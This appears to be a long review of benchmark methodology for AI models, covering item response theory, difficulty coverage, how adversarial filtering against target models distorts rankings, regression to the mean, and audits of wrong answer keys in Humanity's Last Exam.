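Average error is a fair measure of difficulty if the same systems answer every item. Otherwise, items given to weaker systems will look harder than they are. Item response theory corrects for this by accounting for the systems' abilities. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes how to apply it to AI by treating a task, such as a video game, as the item and an AI system as the test-taker.

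In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, each test-taker $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Plotting this probability against ability for one item gives an item characteristic curve, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* illustrates. Plotting it against difficulty for one model gives the kind of curve that Mehrbakhsh and colleagues use, although theirs can have any shape.

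Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this model to a plain failure rate because difficulty should also reflect how capable the models are that fail an item. The one-parameter model does not achieve this when every model answers every item. If $r_j$ is the number of items that model $j$ gets right and $t_i$ the number of models that get item $i$ right, the log-likelihood, which measures how well the parameters fit the answers, is

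$$\sum_j \theta_j r_j - \sum_i b_i t_i - \sum_{i,j} \log\left(1 + e^{\theta_j - b_i}\right)$$

The one-parameter model uses only the number of models that solve each item and the number of items each model solves. Two items that six of twelve models solve get the same difficulty, even if the six strongest models solve one and the six weakest solve the other. The second item may well have a wrong answer key, but the one-parameter model cannot detect this. With complete data, it ranks items exactly as the failure rate does and mainly changes the distances between them. It is more useful when answers are missing. A two-parameter model also estimates how sharply success on each item rises with ability, so it does take account of which models solved it.

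Sun and colleagues compared the two models with a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and it favored the simpler model on 21 of 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the estimates from the two-parameter model were less reliable. A more detailed model is hard to fit with so few test-takers, but this does not mean the simpler one describes the items correctly.

### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

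Sun and colleagues place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treat the benchmark as a distribution over that scale. A benchmark's user may care about another distribution, such as the mix of tasks in a particular job, which they call the target. Let $D_B$ be one model's lead over another on the benchmark and $D_\mu$ its lead under the target distribution. They prove that

$$|D_B - D_\mu| \le L \cdot W_1$$

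where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance one would have to move the items along the scale to turn the benchmark's distribution into the target. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes along the scale. If the lead under the target is larger than $L \cdot W_1$, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

We can apply this to models A and B by placing the easy, medium and hard items at 0, 0.5 and 1. Turning the original mix into the adversarial one means moving half of all items from easy to hard, so $W_1$ is 0.5. A's lead is +10 points on easy items, −5 on medium items and −20 on hard items. That is a drop of 30 points over the whole scale, so the bound is 30 × 0.5 = 15 points. A's overall lead changes by exactly that much, from 2.5 to −12.5. Because the original lead is smaller than the bound, the theorem does not guarantee that the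 ranking stays the same, and in this case it changes.

Finding $L$ requires knowing how both models perform at each difficulty. Anyone with that information can also reweight the results and calculate the lead directly, so the bound is mainly useful for seeing which benchmarks could be misleading. Some sampling error also remains after repeated attempts. Even with 32 attempts by each model on each of 30 questions, the version of the theorem that allows for this error adds almost nine points to the bound at 95% confidence.

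Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty for most benchmarks from the answers of 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. For four benchmarks of agentic tasks, they used published results for stronger commercial models. They then compared each benchmark's distribution of difficulty with a uniform distribution, which gives all parts of the scale equal weight. The average distance between the two was at least 0.10 on 10 of the 25 benchmarks. It was largest (0.178) for *ScienceQA*, a set of school science questions, and smallest (0.036) for *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

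Their other measure is the size of coverage gaps, which are stretches of the scale without any items. On eight benchmarks, the widest gap was at least a tenth of the scale. The 2024 edition of *AIME* has only 30 questions, and its five widest gaps add up to half of the scale. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a gap, no number of repeated runs can reliably detect the improvement. Developers who use *AIME* to monitor training may therefore abandon a model that is improving.

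The one-parameter model that supplies these difficulties rules out both problems. It assumes that a model with greater ability is more likely to succeed at every difficulty, so two models' curves never cross, their ranking is the same on every mix of items, and no improvement can be confined to a narrow band of difficulty. If ranking reversals and local improvements do occur, as Sun and colleagues assume, the one-parameter model can only be an approximation.

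It may still be useful, since a rough difficulty scale is enough to draw curves of any shape. Their data sometimes departs from the model. The model with the lower overall score did better on an individual item in 26% of comparisons on *MedQA*, a set of medical exam questions, and in 4% on the 2024 *AIME*. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, especially on *MedQA*, where each model had only four attempts per item.

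### Which mix of difficulties should count

Sun and colleagues use a uniform target when nobody has specified another one. Suppose we know only that one model leads by five points when every part of the difficulty scale counts equally, and not where on the scale it leads. Equal weights guarantee that the lead will appear as five points. Any other weighting gives some region less weight, and the lead might be concentrated there and so appear smaller. Sun and colleagues prove that only the uniform distribution gives this guarantee.

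The choice of weights changes which of models A and B scores higher. B leads by 66.7% to 61.7% with equal weights, but A leads by 80% to 77.5% on the original mix. A company whose customers mostly send easy requests should choose A, because weighting the three levels equally would ignore what it knows about its customers. Sun and colleagues call the uniform distribution a default for when such information is missing, and say that users should check whether a benchmark's weighting suits their purpose.

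"Equal weight" also depends on the difficulty scale. The theorem determines which weights are neutral for a given scale, but not which scale to use. Items spread evenly over failure rates are not spread evenly over the difficulties of the one-parameter model, which stretches the ends of the scale. Sun and colleagues set the easiest item to 0 and the hardest to 1, so a single extreme item can squeeze all the others together. If none of the 12 models ever solves an item, the answers show only that its difficulty is high, and the estimate of how high depends largely on an assumption built into the method.

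Mehrbakhsh and colleagues are less consistent on this point. They want to recover accuracy on the original distribution, but as a single-number summary they recommend the area under the characteristic curve, which they note gives equal weight to every part of the difficulty scale. This area and accuracy on the original distribution can rank models differently. On Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional network from the simple adversarial version was more accurate on the original images than the ordinary one (90.74% against 90.32%), but its area was smaller (92.46 against 92.87). These differences are tiny, but reweighted accuracy is the better summary for anyone interested in the original distribution.

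Some evidence suggests that a more even spread of difficulty helps. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to spread difficulty more evenly within each one. They compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the average ranking on the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random raised it only to 0.895. One benchmark, *Minerva-Math*, accounts for about 60% of the total gain, and three of the eight did not improve. Agreement with other mathematics benchmarks is also limited evidence of validity, since they may share the same faults.

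The original distribution also has problems. Some benchmarks have no useful one, because nobody can say what the natural mix of, for example, graduate-level science questions would be. Others have a misleading one. Reweighting results to match SNLI's original mix, for instance, would restore the points a model earns from annotation artifacts. Reweighting can show how a model would have scored on the original benchmark, but not whether that benchmark was a good test.

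### Items that people write

Most of the adversarial benchmarks discussed so far do not meet the recovery condition. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that builders usually construct or select hard items "in a very particular way". They say that accuracy on the original distribution cannot be recovered if nobody knows exactly how this changed the items within each difficulty level.

Writers who try to fool a model change much more than the number of hard items. They may neglect some topics, as with the questions about dates, or turn to wordplay. The *Toolbox Murders* item may be as difficult as an ordinary inference that requires careful reading, but it should not get the same weight if ordinary text contains almost nothing like it. Grouping items by type as well as by difficulty would correct for the shortage of date questions, as long as some remain, but a type of item that never occurs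 in the original distribution should get no weight.

Using language models to write items of a chosen difficulty raises the same problem. Sun and colleagues fill gaps in difficulty coverage with BenchFill, which has a model rewrite existing items until one has roughly the desired difficulty. On eight benchmarks, adding three items to each reduced the total width of the three widest gaps by 21% to 39%. A second model checked the answers, and at least three human experts then reviewed each item. The procedure sets where a new item lies on the difficulty scale, but the reviewers must judge whether it tests the same ability as the items near it.

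An item can become harder without requiring more ability. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question that combines ten simple additions and requires all ten answers to be right. They call this amalgamation and consider it a common trick in adversarial testing and in benchmarks designed to be harder than their predecessors. A model that gets each sum right 95% of the time would pass such a question only about 60% of the time if its errors were independent. On a scale based on failure rates, the ten additions could therefore appear as difficult as a single algebra problem.

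This limitation is more basic than the choice of weights, because controlling for difficulty assumes that items at the same level are interchangeable, or at least that their mix is the same in both benchmarks. Sun and colleagues build this assumption into their notation by writing a model's expected performance as a function of difficulty alone. For human-written items, a characteristic curve still describes how a model did on the benchmark where it was measured, but it is not a sound basis for predicting accuracy on others.

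### Difficulty estimated from models

Even when all items come from one pool, their estimated difficulty depends on which models answered them. If most of those models share a quirk, the items that trigger it will look hard. A new model without the quirk will then seem unusually good at hard items, although it has only avoided a mistake that the others make.

Sun and colleagues checked how much their difficulty estimates depend on any one model by leaving out each of the 12 models in turn. For every benchmark, the new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or more on average, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91, so no single model determines the results. But this check cannot detect quirks that several models share. For example, three of the 12 are Qwen models from Alibaba, so any quirk common to all three would still affect the estimates when one is left out.

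The choice of models mattered more in *RIDE* (2025), which estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics problems from the answers of 35 models. The estimates correlated at 0.34 with human difficulty ratings, but at only 0.28 when they came from Qwen models alone. Using a single family evidently changed the ordering of the problems somewhat, but these correlations don't show which estimates are better for comparing models.

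*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers (the models) and far more items than the exams for which psychologists developed these methods. The models' abilities may also fall into clusters, for example when many models are variants of a few popular ones.

In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*) found that the error in estimated item difficulty shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Running the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in that model's results but does not increase the number of distinct models.

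They also analyzed answers to *MMLU* from 6,544 model entries, many of them variants of the same models. In high school government and politics, models derived from Mistral clustered together, with different average probabilities of answering correctly from other models with the same estimated ability. The family therefore had its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses across the questions.

A single difficulty scale suited some subjects much better than others. In high school psychology, one underlying dimension accounted for 64% of the variation in the models' answers and was 12.7 times as important as the next. In abstract algebra, it accounted for 26% and was only 1.7 times as important. When several abilities matter this much, equally difficult items can be quite different, and a model's curve depends on which of them the benchmark contains. Takayama and Shimizu treat these results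 as exploratory, partly because the data came from two leaderboards that tested models in different ways.

### Rating what an item requires

Another option is to rate the items. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics that describe how much an item demands, including scales for logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and the researchers report good agreement with human ratings. They then drew a characteristic curve for each of 15 models on each scale and summarized each curve as an ability level.

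Rating items on separate scales distinguishes items that a single scale would group together. A story in which Sally looks for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. If a model's ability is 2 on a scale where an item demands 4, we can predict that the model will fail and explain why. Combining easy tasks into a longer one is rated on its own scale, called volume, so ten easy additions do not count as harder arithmetic. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that a model's scores stay the same when other models join the comparison, because the ratings do not depend on which models fail an item.

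The ratings depend on the rubrics and on the language model that applies them, so this method replaces one source of error with another. A rubric can omit a relevant ability, and the rating model may misjudge an item for the same reason that other models fail it. The two approaches are more informative together. If an item is rated low on every scale but most models get it wrong, its difficulty probably comes from something other than the intended ability, such as unclear wording, a quirk the models share or an incorrect answer key.

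## Does the choice of target model distort the ranking of other models?

When test items are selected because a target model gets them wrong, that model is at a disadvantage on the test. Readers could ignore its score and compare only the other models, but that comparison is fair only if the selection affects them all equally. A test that targets one company's model may also be harder for models trained in a similar way. The ranking of the other models would then depend on which model was targeted, which has nothing to do with the ability being tested.

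### One filter, 18 target models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, investigated this with AFLite, which removes items that simple classifiers can answer from a model's embeddings. To filter only the test set, without letting its items influence the classifiers, they ran AFLite on the training items as usual and, in each round, applied the same classifiers and removal threshold to the test items.

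They repeated this with 18 language models as the target, from the tiny MiniBERTa to versions of DeBERTa with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The tests were SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They also trained all 18 models separately on the full training data and scored each on every filtered test, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs.

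Stronger targets generally produced harder tests. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing. The common-sense tests changed less, and most models stayed far above chance. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better as the target became stronger, perhaps because a strong target correctly answers some of the items that mislead weak models, and filtering then removes those items.

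The ranking of the models changed with the target. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although their exact order varied. On MultiNLI and SNLI, strong targets changed the order much more. Models did especially badly when they had started from the same pretrained model as the target. Nearly all of these models ranked several places lower than on the unfiltered test, and none ranked higher. Since each model and its target had been trained separately for the task, their shared weaknesses probably came from pretraining.

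The filter also favored items that people disagree about. Five people labeled each item in MultiNLI and SNLI, and both datasets include only items on which at least three agreed, so agreement on any item is at least 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MultiNLI test and 73.2% on the items left after filtering with the strongest target. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

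They also tested the models on two datasets that people had written to fool a model, and found a similar pattern. Without training on Adversarial NLI, about half of the models were at chance on its first round. On the second and third rounds, most were at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large, the base model of the target in those two rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, whose reading questions were written against three different targets, stronger targets again led to lower scores for all models. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets for these datasets, so these results are much weaker evidence about rankings than those of the filtering experiments.

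### Bias or noise

Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable rankings. Each target may bias the test towards items that suit some models better than others, or the changes in rank may be mostly noise. A strong target leaves items on which every model is close to guessing, so the scores are close together and a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

The MultiNLI ranking may be very noisy. With the strongest targets, the 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so adjacent models in the ranking were only 0.6 points apart on average. If 2,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, and adjacent models would often swap places by chance.

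But noise does not easily explain why models fell on tests filtered with their own base model. Random reshuffling pulls strong models down the ranking and pushes weak ones up, yet none of these models rose. The extra disadvantage for the target's relatives therefore looks like a real bias, while the changes among the other models may be largely noise. Filtering two halves of a dataset separately with the same target could test this, since a bias would produce a similar ranking in both halves and noise would not.

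Close rankings are unstable even if no model helped select the items. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked 173 entries on *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, using thousands of random samples of the tasks. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, but the plausible ranks of the top 13 overlapped, so the benchmark could not reliably separate them. Each sample contained only about 268 tasks, which somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty. A filter that discards most of a test also increases uncertainty because fewer items remain, and reporting a range of plausible ranks for each model would show this.

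Hard items can also improve a ranking. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that a difficult subset of texts reproduced the ranking on the whole set better than a random subset did. This is consistent with the MultiNLI result if the models' scores still differed clearly on the difficult texts. Phang and colleagues, including Bowman, think adversarial tests can be useful if builders take care, a milder view than Bowman's own.

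### Selecting a model's unlucky answers

A target model can also fail an item by chance, because a language model's output is usually partly random. A filter that keeps every item the model fails on a single attempt will therefore include some that it normally gets right. The model will do better on these at the next attempt without having improved, an effect called regression to the mean.

Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering an item correctly, and suppose its attempts are independent. The filter keeps the item with probability $1-p$. The probability that the model fails the item and then answers it correctly on a retest is $p(1-p)$. The expected accuracy on the retest is therefore

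$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

where $E$ is the average over all items before filtering, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on each of half the items and a 10% chance on each of the rest, so its expected accuracy is 50%. The filter keeps the items the model gets wrong, which on average are a tenth of the easy items and nine tenths of the hard ones. The model scored zero on these items when the filter selected them, but its expected accuracy on a retest is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%.

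The size of the rebound depends on how much $p$ varies across items. If the model had a 50% chance on every item, accuracy would return to 50%, because the filter would select only items the model had missed by chance. If the model always got the same half of the items wrong and the other half right, accuracy would stay at zero.

This exaggerates how much later models improve on the target. In the example, an identical copy of the target would score 18% on its first attempt, which would look like an 18-point improvement over the target's original zero. If a new model scored 30%, only 12 of the 30 points would reflect an improvement over the target.

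*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes this problem. Although its questions had been screened against leading models, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished benchmark and o1 scored 8.0%. The paper attributes such scores to noise in the models' answers and warns that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Screening was also looser for multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the total, which could pass if the models did worse than guessing on average. The published score of a model used in the screening comes from a new attempt, so it already includes much of the rebound and is a better baseline for later models than zero.

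A small change to the target can produce a rebound too, even if the target itself repeats most of its mistakes. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) built an exam from 889 short computer programs whose output Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had failed to predict in four attempts. When tested again without random sampling, the model got only 12 right. After one round of training, four versions of it got between 92 and 131 right. Schröder then built a new exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the model's answers. On this exam, the first round of training raised average accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, although two more rounds raised it to 16.7%.

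Schröder concludes that the first gain on the original exam was largely regression to the mean. On the new exam, accuracy after the first round fell by 37.1 points on items the untrained model had answered correctly and rose by 3.8 points on items it had missed, as regression to the mean would predict. But accuracy rose more on the original exam, by 9 to 13 points, although that exam also consisted of missed items. The two exams used different mixes of programs, so the training may have helped more with the kinds in the original exam.

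### Tests on current language models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on recent models in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. They started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check whether this had distorted the scores, they also selected questions using six of the models and tested the seventh on those questions. They report figures for six of the seven models when left out of the selection.

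| Model | All questions | Selected by the other six models | Selected by all seven models | Questions that only this model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

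The last column is the difference in size between the two selected sets. For example, when Llama joined the group, it added 191 questions that only it had got wrong, and its score fell by 6 points. The other five models' scores fell by between 0.8 and 3.2 points when each joined.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection preserves the ranking. This has to be true for the seven models used for the selection, because the filter removes only questions that all seven got right, so each loses the same number of correct answers. The test with one model left out is more informative. Its ranking matches the one on all the questions, except that Gemma-3 and Nemotron trade places by 0.2 points.

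A model outside the group gained more. Qwen3.8-27B scored 72.0% on all the questions, 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B, but the two tied at 59.0% on the selected ones. The filter had removed 969 questions, all of which gemma-4 had answered correctly. Judging by the scores, Qwen had missed about 50 of them, and those errors no longer counted against it. Even this lenient filter therefore erased a small lead, although it could hardly have changed the order of models ten points apart.

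A filter that used a single target had a much larger effect. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges to remove those that models could answer from the options alone. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each question, in eight different orders, and removed the items it got right at least five times. On the removed items, Haiku's accuracy without the question was 80.0% and GPT-5.6's was 78.9%. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku's accuracy was only 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-5.6's was still 51.5%.

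Models that resembled Haiku seemed to lose more accuracy from the filter. Across 12 other models, the more often a model picked the same option as Haiku, the larger the gap between its accuracy on the removed items and on the remaining items (a correlation of 0.89). Without one model that answered A to nearly everything, the correlation falls to 0.58, which is only weak evidence with 11 models.

These figures are for models guessing without seeing the question. When the models could read the questions, Haiku ranked fourth of 13 on a sample of the removed items and fifth on a sample of the remaining ones, half a point behind fourth place. The filter severely distorted the comparison of guessing without the question, which it was based on, but barely affected Haiku's rank on the ordinary exam.

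*JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests, raises the opposite concern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 3,350 harmful questions and kept the 1,935 that at least two of them refused. Because refusal is the desired response, this filter selected questions that the models had handled well, so any bias should make related models look safer. The researchers then turned the questions into conversations designed to elicit harmful answers and rated the responses from 1 to 10 for safety.

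They then compared 15 models from the five families used in the filter with three models from other families. The two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.30). Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8, well above the outside models' 6.17, but Gemini and DeepSeek models averaged about 5.6. If the filter favored every participating family, it should have raised the scores of all five.

But with only three outside models, this check could easily miss a real bias. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points in favor of the filter's families, so a large advantage is possible. Claude and GPT models may also be safer, and the comparison cannot separate that from any help from the filter. Scoring all the models on a sample of the 1,415 discarded questions would be a better test, because it would show whether the families' advantage depends on the selection.

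Two other checks found stable rankings. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge conversations, uses a model to write its test conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. *RankJudge* attributes the remaining bias to whichever model wrote the conversations. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that making the threshold for selecting questions stricter or looser also barely changed the ranking. Neither check varied the target of an adversarial filter, so they do not settle whether Phang and colleagues' results apply to current models.

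### Several targets and repeated attempts

Many benchmark builders now use several target models from different companies. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to select its hardest groups of tasks. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested 2,200 candidate questions on four models from four companies and sent human reviewers the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly.

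Using several target models still puts the whole group at a disadvantage. The *ARCH-B* rule limits the four models' average score on the selected questions to 50% at the time of selection, however good the models are, and they averaged 36%. This limit does not apply to a fifth model. Phang and colleagues expect a varied group to reduce the disadvantage for any one target and perhaps make the ranking more stable, but they note that it costs more and would not stop the filter from favoring items on which people disagree.

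The rule for combining the models' answers also matters. If one failure is enough to keep an item, each model's peculiar mistakes affect which items are kept, as Llama's did in *OpenTWBench*. Requiring most of the models to fail reduces this problem but does not help with mistakes they share, so the models should come from different families.

Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck only if the filter requires repeated failure. In the example with the 90% and 10% items, the target's retest accuracy is 18% after one failure, 11% after two failures in a row and 10.1% after three. It cannot fall below 10%, because the model answers even the hard items correctly 10% of the time. If the filter instead keeps an item when the model fails at least once in four attempts, retest accuracy rises to about 30%. As Schröder points out, an item that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 34% chance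 of passing this filter.

Whichever selection rule they use, builders can measure the target's accuracy on new attempts not used for selection. *Phantom Gains* (2026) selected 1,163 mathematics problems that a model had solved about half the time in eight attempts, then measured its accuracy again with 128 new attempts. The change in average accuracy, from 52.2% to 55.2%, was small because the selection had excluded problems that the model had solved rarely or almost always.

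Results selected for being extreme rebound much more on new attempts. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalyzed a benchmark that compares results on tasks with and without an added skill. In cases selected because the skill seemed to hurt, the average loss was 56.2 points on the attempts used for selection and 9.9 on new ones. Most of the apparent harm was luck, but some remained. New attempts by a target model can likewise separate chance mistakes from repeatable ones, but they do not remove the effect of a real quirk, because the model will make that mistake again.

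### Excluded targets and unfiltered controls

Leaving the target models out of the comparison avoids their direct disadvantage. Phang and colleagues recommend against using the targets to measure how difficult an adversarial test is, and the *RankJudge* result suggests that the ranking of the other models can remain stable when a different model builds the test. But models related to the target may still be at a disadvantage. Excluding the targets also removes some of the scores that readers most want, since builders often choose the best available models as targets.

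The targets matter less as newer models join a benchmark. Seven weeks after Huang and colleagues fixed their group of seven targets, the leaderboard contained 108 models, 22 of which scored above the best target. The targets' scores no longer affected the top of the ranking, although newer models from the same families might still share their weaknesses.

An unfiltered control set is the most useful remedy because it can reveal a distortion that the others miss. Builders score every model on the filtered test and on a random sample of the original pool, then compare how much each model's score drops. If the scores of the targets or their relatives drop more than those of other models with similar control scores, the selection has probably put them at a disadvantage. We can tell that *OpenTWBench* erased gemma-4's lead over Qwen only because the models were also scored on all 2,665 questions.

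When a program filters an existing pool, the control items already exist, so builders only have to run the models on them. When people write items to fool a model, there is no unfiltered pool, so builders have to pay a second group to write items without a model, as Kaushik and colleagues did. If the control set is too small to distinguish the models, a different ranking on the hard test is not evidence of bias.

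## Are the hardest items often the defective ones?

An unfiltered control set can reveal that a filter favors some models, but not whether the items the filter kept have correct answer keys. Mislabeled items tend to fall in the hard-to-learn region of a data map, and annotators agree less about the items that AFLite keeps. Selecting for difficulty causes some of this, even when a benchmark's builders are no more careless than anyone else.

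### How a filter concentrates wrong keys

Suppose builders start with 10,000 candidate items, of which 500 (5%) have a wrong answer key. A model is marked wrong on 95% of those 500, or 475 items, however good it is, because it matches a wrong key only when it makes the same mistake as the item's writer. The number of real failures depends on how well it does on the 9,500 sound items.

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items it fails | Wrong-key items it "fails" | Wrong keys among its failures | Wrong keys left if checkers catch 80% of them |
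|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 16.7% |
| 99% | 95 | 475 | 83% | 50% |

In general, if a share $e$ of the pool has wrong keys, the model fails a share $f$ of those, and its accuracy on sound items is $a$, then

$$\text{share of wrong keys among failures} = \frac{e f}{e f + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

A better target model leaves fewer sound items in the test but nearly all of those with wrong keys. If the target's accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, checkers would have to catch 95% of the wrong keys instead of 80% to hold the share of wrong keys at 4.8%, and the items would be harder to check. The last column assumes that checkers never reject a sound item.

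The example also assumes that wrong answer keys are as common among easy items as among hard ones. Writers probably make more mistakes on hard questions, which would raise the shares further. When people rewrite an item until a model gets it wrong, each new version is another chance to introduce an error. This is consistent with Adversarial NLI, where verifiers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent failures once the target model was stronger.

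### How *Humanity's Last Exam* chose its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* applied a filter of this kind before human review. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025, and *Nature* published the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 public questions. About 41% are mathematics, and the others range from hummingbird tendons to the translation of a Roman tombstone.

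Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation, and several leading models tried to solve it. Only questions that the models all failed went on to human reviewers. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this filter. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and 95% of those passed, they would make up about a quarter of the 13,000. Nobody knows the real share, but a filter that passes fewer than one attempt in five can greatly increase the proportion of errors.

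The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. The organizers picked the winners, so contributors had a reason to write good questions, but a question that the models solved earned nothing. A contributor who had misread a source would see every model "fail" and get the same encouragement as one who had found a truly difficult problem.

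The reviewers all had graduate degrees. In the first round, one to three of them commented on each question and helped improve it. In the second, organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set from about 6,000 candidates. But the instructions did not require reviewers to fully verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Many questions need graduate-level expertise, so a reviewer could approve one without working through the solution.

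When the exam came out, leading models scored below 10%. The *Nature* paper describes such low scores as partly a result of the exam's design, and leaves open how low the models' true ability on these questions is. The scores also provide no evidence that the answer keys are right, because an exam whose keys were all wrong would produce scores near zero too. Wrong keys become easier to notice once models can solve many of the sound questions.

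### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed odd questions while testing its agents on Humanity's Last Exam. It then had biology and chemistry experts check the answers with help from its tools. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), which quotes the audit, FutureHouse found that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only questions in these fields.

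One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which only five atoms have ever existed. FutureHouse objects that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that studies of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. It blames the incentives, which it thinks encouraged "gotcha" questions that confused their own writers and reviewers.

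Another question asks how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the American pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring pharmacists to use ampules immediately. FutureHouse reports that AI research tools often arrive at the keyed answer because of an online slide presentation that can give the wrong impression. On this question, a model that relies on the slides would score better than one that interprets the standard correctly.

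An answer that conflicts with the literature is not necessarily wrong, since the exam accepted questions based on unpublished research. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, using more than one reviewer per question, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, as in a setup close to FutureHouse's, the figure would be 25%, just below FutureHouse's range of 25.3% to 32.7%. Most of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how they count disagreements. Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam as a whole.

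In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models they also tested. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and the company's experts made the final decision. These experts approved 668 items unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections for flawed items that seemed repairable, which produced another 1,143 usable items. Zhai and colleagues classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

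The number of sound questions was probably higher than 668. Many repairs concerned the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and questions went into the uncertain group if the team lacked the expertise to settle them. The scores give a better estimate of how many questions had defects that mattered. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer key had changed, GPT-5.2 improved from 14.4% to 52.5%, while its score on all text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only questions. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same figure.

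One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is how often the second model accepts a draft if both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because small rounding differences on the hardware could occasionally cause a rejection. The corrected key is exactly 1, as the theory implies. Under the original key, a strong model could easily have been marked wrong because it knew the method well.

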